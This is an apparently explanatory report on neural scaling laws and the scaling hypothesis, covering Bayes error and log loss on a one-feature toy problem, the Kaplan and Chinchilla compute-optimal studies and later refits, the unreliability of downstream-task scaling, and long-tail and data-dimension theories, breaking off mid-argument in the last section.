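# Neural scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis: what they predict, and where they fail on small or simple classification tasks

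## What are an underlying distribution, a scaling law and the scaling hypothesis?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output using many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training starts with random parameters, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the outputs closer to those answers. A small network may have a few thousand parameters, while the largest language models, the networks behind chatbots, have more than a trillion.

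Neural scaling laws describe how, on many kinds of data, a neural network's error on new examples falls along a smooth, predictable curve as engineers add parameters, training examples and *compute*, the total amount of calculation used in training. AI developers use these curves to plan their largest training runs. The scaling hypothesis goes beyond the measured curves and holds that this kind of growth is the main route to better learning and, in its boldest form, to general intelligence.

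There are also cases, mostly small or simple classification tasks, where a larger network or more data does not improve the results, or makes them worse. Whether these cases conflict with the scaling laws depends on how well the network could have done, and we need some terms from statistics to work that out.

### Problems, datasets and distributions

A *classifier* assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. The *underlying distribution* is the probability law of the process that produces the inputs and their labels. It determines how often each input occurs and, for each input, how often each label occurs with it. *Classification Fundamentals*, a set of MIT graduate course notes, states the usual assumption that this distribution is unknown but does not change.

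A researcher works with a dataset, which is a finite sample from the distribution. In *The Art of Misclassification*, Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) complain that practitioners often confuse this sample with the problem. They define the *classification problem* as the search for the model with the highest expected accuracy over all the datasets that the classes could generate. A lookup table that stores every training example is perfect on its own dataset but may be worthless on the problem, because it has no answer for an input it does not contain.

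*Training error* is the share of the training examples that a classifier gets wrong. *Test error* is the share it gets wrong among examples kept out of training, and it estimates the chance of a mistake on a fresh draw from the distribution. A classifier *overfits* when it learns chance features of its training sample, so that its training error is low but its test error is much higher. It *underfits* when it fails to learn a real pattern in the data.

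Often the input does not fully determine the label. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona list several reasons: the recorded features may be too few, a sensor may fail, someone may make a typing error, or the question may have no single right answer. *Label noise*, in the broad sense, is any randomness in the label that the input does not determine. For example, two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes even if nobody made a mistake. For a classifier that receives only the test results, this has the same effect as a clerical error.

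### The one-feature problem

Franco and colleagues supply an example small enough to work out completely. Each input is one number, x, between 0 and 1. There are two equally common classes, A and B. Class A has probability density 2x, so its examples crowd toward the right end of the interval, and class B has density 2(1 − x), so its examples crowd toward the left. (The factor 2 makes each density integrate to 1.)

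Since each class makes up half of the examples, class A contributes x to the overall density at x and class B contributes 1 − x. These add up to 1 everywhere, so every value of x is equally likely, and the probability that an example at x belongs to class A is x. At x = 0.8, eight examples in ten are A and two are B, and nothing in the input distinguishes them.

Someone who knew all this would do best to answer A when x is above 0.5 and B when it is below, because at a given x, answering A is wrong with probability 1 − x and answering B is wrong with probability x. The rule that always picks the likelier class is the *Bayes classifier*, and MIT's notes prove that no classifier has a lower error rate. Its chance of error at x is the smaller of x and 1 − x. Plotted over the interval, this is a triangle with base 1 and height 0.5, and its area, 0.25, is the average error rate. The *Bayes error*,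 the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a problem, is thus 25% here, and the best possible accuracy is 75%.

A network cannot beat that figure, even with a trillion parameters or a trillion training examples, but its measured accuracy can come out higher by chance. On a test set of 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points, so a reading of 77% would not be surprising.

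A classifier is therefore best judged by its *excess error*, which is its error rate minus the Bayes error. If the Bayes error is 25%, a network that errs on 27% of new examples has an excess error of 2 points and can improve very little. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, conclude that training a larger model is unlikely to help when the gap to the optimum is small. The optimum is unknown for real data, but Ushio and colleagues estimate limits of this kind from *soft labels*, which give a probability for each class instead of a single class. One way to get soft labels is to average many people's judgments of the same item. The main reason for using the artificial one-feature problem is that its limit is known exactly.

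The Bayes error also depends on which inputs we record. If a second measurement could separate the As from the Bs at x = 0.8, recording it would lower the Bayes error. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more context would resolve, as when the prompt omits a fact, from uncertainty that no context would resolve because the right answer is a matter of taste. A larger network does not reduce either kind of uncertainty.

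*Interpolation* means fitting every training label exactly, including the noisy ones. The nearest-neighbour rule does this in the crudest way, by giving each new input the label of the closest training example. With unlimited data, that example has practically the same x as the new input, and by the formula in MIT's notes their labels disagree with probability 2x(1 − x). This averages to one third over the interval. So on the one-feature problem, the rule has zero training error but a test error of 33.3% even with infinitely many examples, more than 8 points above the Bayes error. Interpolation does not always raise test error this much. According to the same notes, some very large networks fit their training data perfectly and keep improving on new data.

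### What log loss measures

Accuracy depends only on which class the classifier picks. Most networks output a probability for each class, and training usually minimises the *log loss*, or cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averaged over examples. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.8 for the true label gives a loss of 0.22 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. With two classes, a model that always outputs 50% has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats on every example.

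The best possible log loss on the one-feature problem comes from a model that outputs exactly x as the probability of class A. At a given x its expected loss is

−x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

This quantity is the *entropy* of the label, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows x. Each of its two terms averages 1/4 over the interval, so the average entropy is 0.5 nats. Giving each label a probability of 1/2 results in a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so perfect knowledge of the distribution lowers the loss by only about 0.193 nats.

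Now take a model that outputs some other probability, q, at a point where the true probability of class A is p. Its expected loss there is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Adding and subtracting the entropy turns this into

[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first bracket is the entropy again, and no choice of model affects it. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of the model from the truth. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaging over all inputs yields an exact identity, which Majumdar applies to language models:

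expected log loss = entropy of the label given the input + average divergence of the model from the underlying distribution.

This is why so much work on scaling uses log loss instead of accuracy. A model with a lower expected log loss than another is closer to the underlying distribution, as measured by the divergence. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls losses like this *strictly proper*, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise them.

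The identity applies only to fresh examples. A network that interpolates can push its log loss on the training set toward zero. On the one-feature problem, if the log loss on a large training set is far below 0.5 nats, the network must have memorized noise.

Four simple models show how accuracy and log loss come apart on the one-feature problem.

| Probability that the model gives to class A | Accuracy | Expected log loss (nats) | Divergence from the truth (nats) |
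|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | 75% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.75 when x is above 0.5, otherwise 0.25 | 75% | 0.562 | 0.062 |
| 0.99 when x is above 0.5, otherwise 0.01 | 75% | 1.159 | 0.659 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |

The model that outputs 0.99 has the best possible accuracy, but its log loss is far worse than that of always outputting 0.5. It has poor *calibration*, which is the agreement between a model's probabilities and the observed frequencies. When this model outputs 0.99, the class occurs only 75% of the time. The model that outputs 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but it still has the distribution wrong because it outputs the same probability for x = 0.51 and x = 0.99.

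Berta and colleagues use this distinction to split log loss into *calibration error* and *refinement error*. Calibration error is the part that a suitable correction of the outputs after training can remove. For the 0.99 model, replacing every 0.99 with 0.75 and every 0.01 with 0.25 would recover 0.597 of the 0.659 nats. Refinement error is what remains after the best such correction. It includes the entropy and the 0.062 nats that the model loses by ignoring where x lies within each half of the interval. No correction of the outputs can recover those 0.062 nats, because the model gives the same output for very different inputs.

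### Learning curves, power laws and irreducible loss

A *learning curve* plots test error or test loss against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many training sets of each size, because any single set may give unusually good or bad results. They distinguish it from the *training curve*, which follows one network through the steps of its training and which many practitioners also call a learning curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningless without specifying the quantity on which it depends.

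A *power law* is a relation of the form y = A·n^(−α). Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − α log n, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The *exponent* α is the steepness of that line. Multiplying n by k divides y by k^α, whatever the starting value of n.

Even estimating the bias of a coin produces a learning curve of this shape. After N tosses, the excess log loss of the estimate averages about 1/(2N) for large N, which is 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 1,000. This is a power law with exponent 1. *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* (Cho, 2020) uses this example to suggest that the diminishing returns in scaling studies come from log loss itself and may have little to do with neural networks. Cho acknowledges that the derivation is rough. The example makes it plausible that some power law should appear, but it does not explain the exponents in language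 modelling, which are far smaller than 1.

A *scaling law* for a neural network usually adds a constant to the power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss on new data and C may stand for parameters, data or compute. The constant L∞ is the *irreducible loss*, the level that the fitted curve approaches at unlimited scale. The remainder is the reducible loss. Take L∞ = 0.5, A = 1 and α = 0.5, and let C be the number of training examples. The loss is then 0.6 at 100 examples, 0.51 at 10,000 and 0.501 at a million. Each hundredfold increase removes nine tenths of the reducible loss that was left, and yet on ordinary axes the curve seems to have stopped. For the straight line to appear on logarithmic axes, one has to subtract the constant first.

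With small exponents progress becomes very expensive. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, related loss to the number of parameters and report an exponent of 0.24 for images of 8 by 8 pixels and 0.07 for language. At those rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times as many parameters for the images and about 20,000 times as many for language. (For language they could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the constant, so that formula treats the whole loss as reducible.)

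Henighan and colleagues also use the identity above to interpret the two parts of the formula. The irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss estimates the divergence of the model from the true distribution. They state that this assumes a transformer (the network design they used) could match the distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size and compute. If that is false, the fitted constant is too high, because it also includes whatever the network or its training never gets right. Nobody can detect this from the curve alone, without knowing the entropy. In the one-feature problem the entropy is known to be 0.5 nats, so a learning curve that levelled off at 0.55 would show that the model was still missing 0.05 nats, about a quarter of what there was to learn.

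The word "law" may suggest more than researchers have established. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes scaling laws as holding within an architectural family, meaning networks that share a design but differ in size. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local description, since the formula's slope can change from one regime to another.

### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

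*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) uses the term *weak scaling hypothesis* for the claim that a model's test loss falls as a power law in training compute. Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so the claim covers growth in either. It concerns only loss and does not predict which tasks a model will be able to do. The paper writes the power law without a constant term. Taken literally, this cannot be right for a problem with label noise, because the loss of any network must level off at or above the entropy of the labels. The sensible reading is that the power law applies to the reducible loss.

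The *strong scaling hypothesis* is a claim about the abilities that networks gain as they grow. Its best-known wording is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in 2020 in response to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Once researchers have a network design that scales well, they need only train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The claim also depends on varied data, because Gwern expects a network with too little data, or data that is too uniform, to rely on memorised fragments and superficial features. This affects what a failure on a problem with one input and two classes could show about the hypothesis.

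Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define a different strong version, in which new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. They judge it unfalsifiable because its definition includes suddenness and unpredictability. Gwern also thinks that nobody can predict which abilities will appear when, but does not make unpredictability part of the hypothesis. From here on, "strong scaling hypothesis" has Gwern's meaning.

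The term "weak scaling hypothesis" has two quite different uses. Gwern used it for a view that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed from outside to hold in 2020. On this view, general intelligence requires researchers to invent the right algorithms module by module, roughly as a brain has parts, and each module can scale once it is found. This is a view about research strategy, and someone could hold it whether or not test loss follows a power law. From here on, this report uses the term for Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's power-law claim.

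Franco and colleagues use "scaling hypothesis" more loosely than any of these writers. They mean the intuition that the more expressive a model is, the better it will perform as the number of samples grows, and they test this intuition on the one-feature problem.

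## What have the scaling studies measured, and how well do their laws extrapolate?

### Learning curves in four domains

In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, then the largest study of learning curves. It covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each domain, they trained a leading network design on random subsets of a large dataset, starting with a fraction of a percent of the data and roughly doubling the amount each time. At every step they searched for the network size that did best on held-out examples, so the network grew with the data. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

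In all four domains, the error fell as a power law over a wide range, but the exponents differed greatly. The last column below shows what they imply for the amount of data, assuming the power law continues and has no floor.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | log loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | log loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
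| German-to-English translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | wrong first guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| The same photographs | log loss | 0.35 | 7 times |
| The same photographs | true class not in the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |

The three ImageNet rows have different exponents even though they come from the same kind of network and the same photographs, so an exponent depends on the measure of error as well as on the data. Network design mattered less. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a deeper version of one was about 1.5% worse at every data size, with the same slope. The theories that Hestness and colleagues reviewed mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, far steeper than most of those measured.

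Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, the network has too little data to do better than guessing. On ImageNet, this region lasted until about 25 images per class. The second is the power-law region, and the third is a region of irreducible error, where the curve flattens at or above the Bayes error. They reached the third region only on toy problems.

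Learning curves on real data flattened when the network's size was fixed. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend. So when a single network's learning curve levels off, the network may be too small, and it is worth trying a larger one before attributing the plateau to the Bayes error.

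### Power laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied only language but varied network size over a much wider range. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion *tokens* of web text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the network predicts the next one. This is a classification problem with 50,257 classes and very noisy labels, because most sentences can continue in many ways.

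When neither data nor training time held the network back, the test loss in nats per token followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. The formula gives 2.83 nats for 100 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), which is 0.84, so the loss falls by 16%. Doubling N cuts it by 5%.

The exponent was 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute, so ten times the data lowers the loss by 20% and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

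These laws hold only if the other resources are plentiful. With a fixed dataset, larger networks eventually stopped improving and began to overfit. To avoid this, a network eight times as large needed about five times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off above zero, because text has entropy, but their formulas have no constant term to represent this because they saw no sign of it in the range they could measure.

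"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that, as compute increases, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training data as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the network more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as many tokens. GPT-3 and several later models followed this advice.

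### How Chinchilla changed the balance between model and data

Two years later a group at DeepMind came to a different conclusion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

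where D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which they interpret as the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss of a transformer with only N parameters, even if its training were perfect. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a limited number of steps. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point at which a small percentage increase in N lowers the loss as much as the matching decrease in D raises it. The best N therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), or about 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated this power in two other ways, without assuming the formula, and got 0.50 and 0.49. Model and data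 should therefore grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times as large.

They tested this on DeepMind's own model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their new model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the fitted constants, the formula breaks the two losses down as follows:

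| | E | From limited parameters | From limited training data | Total (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little training data, so a smaller network trained on more data could do better. Chinchilla, which was such a network, beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

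Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Why the two studies disagreed

The powers 0.73 and 0.50 lead to very different model sizes at large compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the powers differed because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in all their runs, regardless of length.

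Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and several others with more than 900 training runs. They first copied Kaplan's set-up and then changed one thing at a time. The table gives their estimates on one of two datasets, and the estimates on the other were similar.

| Change (each added to the ones above it) | Power of compute for the best model size |
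|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and an optimizer setting for each model size (with a constant learning rate after warmup) | 0.50 |

(The imitation should be compared with 0.88, which is what Kaplan and colleagues found before they corrected for batch size, the number of tokens processed per adjustment. Their 0.73 includes that correction.)

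The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest. *Warmup* is the first part of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for a small model. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was efficient, which made data look less useful at larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the schedule, but it made little difference.

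*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with much less computation. Kaplan and colleagues had left the *embedding* parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter count. This table is a negligible part of a large model, but in a model with around 10 million other parameters it makes up half. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, left the embeddings out of the count, and got a power between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny real models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

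According to their analysis, the relation between compute and the best model size is not a power law if one leaves out the embeddings, and only resembles one over a limited range. More generally, a law that fits the data closely can still extrapolate badly. When Porian and colleagues imitated Kaplan's set-up, the fitted line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data, but its slope was wrong for larger models.

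### How reliable are the fits now?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from the published plots and found that the formula's fitted constants did not match the data. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500. Like Hoffmann's other two methods, the refitted formula implies that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

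The refit also raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. This change is small relative to the total loss, but it reduces Chinchilla's estimated distance from the floor from 0.23 to 0.16 nats. The estimate also depends on how parameters are counted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) shifted every model's parameter count by up to 40 million in either direction, and the fitted irreducible loss ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. So we can't use such a fit to estimate the entropy of text precisely, and it gives even weaker support for a claim that a language model is within some small distance of the underlying distribution.

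The rule of 20 tokens per parameter was more robust. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15%, and the ratio stayed near 20 under all three. But they kept the formula fixed. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) changed it, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed from the old prediction by a factor of 100 at the largest compute budgets.

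Their objection is that Hoffmann's formula adds up separate terms for model and data, as if the benefit of more data did not depend on the size of the model. In their measurements it does: growing both together helps more than the sum suggests. They raise the two terms jointly to a power k,

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which gives back Hoffmann's formula when k = 1. They compared the formulas on two collections of training runs, with 404 and 134 combinations of model size and data.

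| Average error in predicted loss | Hoffmann's formula | With the extra power k |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the fitted runs | 0.8% in both collections | 0.4% and 0.3% |
| Larger models and more data than any fitted run | 2.5% and 5.2% | 2.3% and 0.7% |
| The same, fitted only to cheap runs | 9.8% and 14.6% | 1.5% and 1.2% |

These percentages look small partly because most of the loss is irreducible. On a loss of 1.92 nats, an error of 5% is about 0.1 nats, which is more than two fifths of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and an error of 14.6% is larger than the entire reducible loss. The new formula does much better on low-compute runs, although the far extrapolations rest on only seven runs in one collection and three in the other.

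Reviews of the field find the same sensitivity to method. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, report that studies differ in the equation they fit, how they train the models and how they do the fitting, and that any of these can change the conclusion. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, note that there has been little work on estimating the laws well, and collected losses from 485 published models to study the question. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic about small models and attribute much of the trouble to poor tuning, but also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

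By my reading, predictions of log loss are usually accurate to about 1% within the measured range for one well-tuned family of networks. Beyond that range, the predictions depend on the choice of formula.

### Image and text classification

The ImageNet results of Hestness and colleagues show that power laws also hold outside language, and later work extended them to much larger image classifiers. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that vision transformers follow a power law when model, data and compute grow together, but that their performance levels off at extreme amounts of compute. It also reports that the largest models gain noticeably only from datasets of more than a billion images.

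Scaling laws fit less consistently on smaller text classification tasks. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained transformers with as few as 10,000 parameters to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text. They then *fine-tuned* each network, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset for one task. The loss followed a power law almost perfectly in the first stage, but after fine-tuning, the fit was close on only four of nine language tasks.

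Ivgi and colleagues measured the fit by R², which is 1 when all points lie on the line and lower when they scatter. They also used the small models to predict the score of a network with 85 million parameters. Five of the nine tasks show the range:

| Task | Training examples | R² | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1: find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | 0.998 | 89.3% | 88.0% |
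| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 98,175 | 0.971 | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 67,349 | 0.951 | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 0.763 | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 9,427 | 0.749 | 70.8% | 71.5% |

All three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples had an R² below 0.85. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a clean scaling law needs enough fine-tuning data and a task that resembles filling in missing words, but nine tasks are too few to confirm this.

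BoolQ has the worst fit but one of the best predictions, probably because accuracy varies so little on it. Always giving the more common answer is right 62% of the time, and the largest network reaches only 71.5%, so a guess of about 70% can't be far off. The MRPC test set has just 408 examples, so when measured accuracy is near 84%, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of 1.8 points. That could easily make a smooth improvement look uneven.

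The straight-line fit is also a problem because Ivgi and colleagues left out a constant for irreducible error. On a task with label noise, a poor fit may therefore mean only that the larger networks have come close to the Bayes error.

### Why a law for loss is not a law for accuracy

Suppose the probability a network gives to the right answer on a two-choice question rises from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51 as the network grows. The log loss falls each time, from 1.20 to 0.92, 0.71 and 0.67 nats. But accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher probability, so the network is marked wrong at the first three sizes and right at the fourth. Over a whole test, accuracy improves smoothly only if the probabilities for different questions pass 0.5 at different network sizes.

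Tests that require several correct steps exaggerate this. If an answer counts only when ten tokens in a row are right, and errors are independent, then raising per-token accuracy from 70% to 90% and then 97% raises the score from 3% to 35% and then 74%. The score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, even though the individual predictions improve gradually.

The loss in a language-model scaling law is also an average over a huge and varied body of text, and any one task resembles only a small part of that text. The average can fall while the predictions that matter for the task stay the same or get worse. For example, if the task is to complete a familiar proverb with a different last word, a network that predicts ordinary text better will assign a higher probability to the usual ending, which is wrong here.

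### How often does task performance scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025). They plotted each task score against the models' log loss on held-out text, and called a task predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable.

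The other 28 behaved in several ways. Some had no trend, and some had a trend buried in noise. Three patterns matter more for extrapolation:

- In *inverse scaling*, larger models do worse. Sengupta and colleagues cite a case from models that combine images and text, where enlarging the part that processes images sometimes lowered performance.
- In *non-monotonic scaling*, the trend reverses. U-shaped curves, which fall and then recover, belong here. In Gadre's data, the scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction as the models improved.
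- In *breakthrough scaling*, often called *emergence*, scores stay near chance and then rise abruptly. In Ivgi's experiments, only networks with at least four layers did significantly better than chance on MRPC.

The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tests, and it could change with either. Lourie and colleagues compared results for ten of the tasks with those from a second group of researchers, and three tasks showed a different pattern. CommonsenseQA, for example, followed a clean law in the second group's results. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ showed no trend in the second group's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over Gadre's wider range. Some of the tasks that look irregular may therefore scale regularly when measured well.

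The choice of held-out text can also change which training data looks better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two web collections fell on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On another task, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better.

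A better measure of success can remove some abrupt jumps, as the ten-token example suggests, but Lourie and colleagues note that others remain. Another response is a more flexible formula. *Broken neural scaling laws*, which Caballero and colleagues proposed, join several power laws smoothly. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where y is the error and x the scale. Well below the break at d, the exponent is c₀. Well above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and f determines how gradual the change is. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the error starts to rise after the break, so the formula can fit a curve that reverses direction.

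This flexibility is more useful for describing a curve after the fact than for predicting one. If all the measured models are well below d, the data contain almost no information about d or c₁, and a simple power law fits just as well. A forecaster who has tested only small models therefore cannot tell from the fit whether the curve will break at a larger scale.

Loss may still be a good guide to ability in a more limited sense. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. A developer could then use loss to choose between two designs. But to know how a model with a still lower loss will score on a particular task, the developer has to train and test it.

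## Why does error fall as a power law on some data and not on simple tasks?

Fitting a power law to a set of losses does not explain why they follow it or when they will stop. Most theories attribute the power law to the structure of the data. Natural text and images contain an enormous number of patterns, most of them rare or fine, and a model learns more of them with each increase in scale. A simple task has few patterns to learn, so these theories predict that its error will fall quickly and then level off.

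### Rare items and long tails

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, built what may be the simplest model that has a power-law learning curve. Every input is one item from a list, such as a word, and each item always has the same label. The learner memorises the label of every item it meets and makes an error on any item it has not met. Suppose item i turns up with probability θᵢ. It causes an error on the next example if it was absent from all n training examples, which has probability (1 − θᵢ)^n, and then appears, which has probability θᵢ. Adding up all the items gives

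expected error after n examples = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n.

With ten equally common items, every θᵢ is 0.1 and the sum is 0.9^n, so the error falls exponentially. It is 35% after 10 examples, 0.5% after 50 and 0.003% after 100.

Now suppose the list is infinite and the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). This is a *Zipf distribution*, and word frequencies roughly follow one. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with a frequency above 1/n, which are about the first n^(1/(1+α)) on the list. The error is the total frequency of the remaining items, which is about n^(−α/(1+α)). So the learning curve is a power law with exponent α/(1+α), which is always below 1.

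| Training examples | Ten equally common items | Zipf, α = 1 (exponent 0.5) | Zipf, α = 0.1 (exponent 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 8.9% | 77% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 2.8% | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.9% | 51% |

Even in the Zipf case, each item's contribution to the error falls exponentially. These exponentials add up to a power law because those for rarer items decay more slowly, and the power law lasts only while there are rarer items still unseen. Hutter used the word frequencies in a 20,469-word book excerpt to calculate the learning curve for classifying its words. A power law with an exponent of about 0.25 fitted the curve up to 1,000 examples. After that, the error fell faster than the power law because a finite text contains a limited number of different words.

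Even when the list is infinite, the error falls quickly, as 1/n, if the frequencies fall exponentially down the list. The log loss of almost any model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data also falls at this rate, as in Cho's coin example. Hutter points out that the same is true of any loss that is quadratic near its minimum. Exponents well below 1/2, such as those for language, therefore need a different explanation, and Hutter conjectures that they require data of unbounded complexity.

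With label noise, the learner has to estimate a probability for each item instead of remembering one label. In Hutter's analysis, the log loss is then the sum of the label entropy, an estimation term of order 1/n, and the power law from the noise-free case. On a short list of items, the loss has no power-law term, only the entropy and the 1/n term.

### The dimension of the data

Inputs such as photographs vary continuously, and no two are identical, so a network has to generalise from similar ones. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the *intrinsic dimension* d of the data, the number of independent ways the inputs vary that are relevant to the task. For images, d can be much smaller than the number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels vary together.

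Their argument has four steps:

1. Cutting a d-dimensional space into cubes with sides of length s takes about s^(−d) cubes. If each cube uses up a fixed number of parameters, a network with N parameters can afford cubes with sides of about N^(−1/d).
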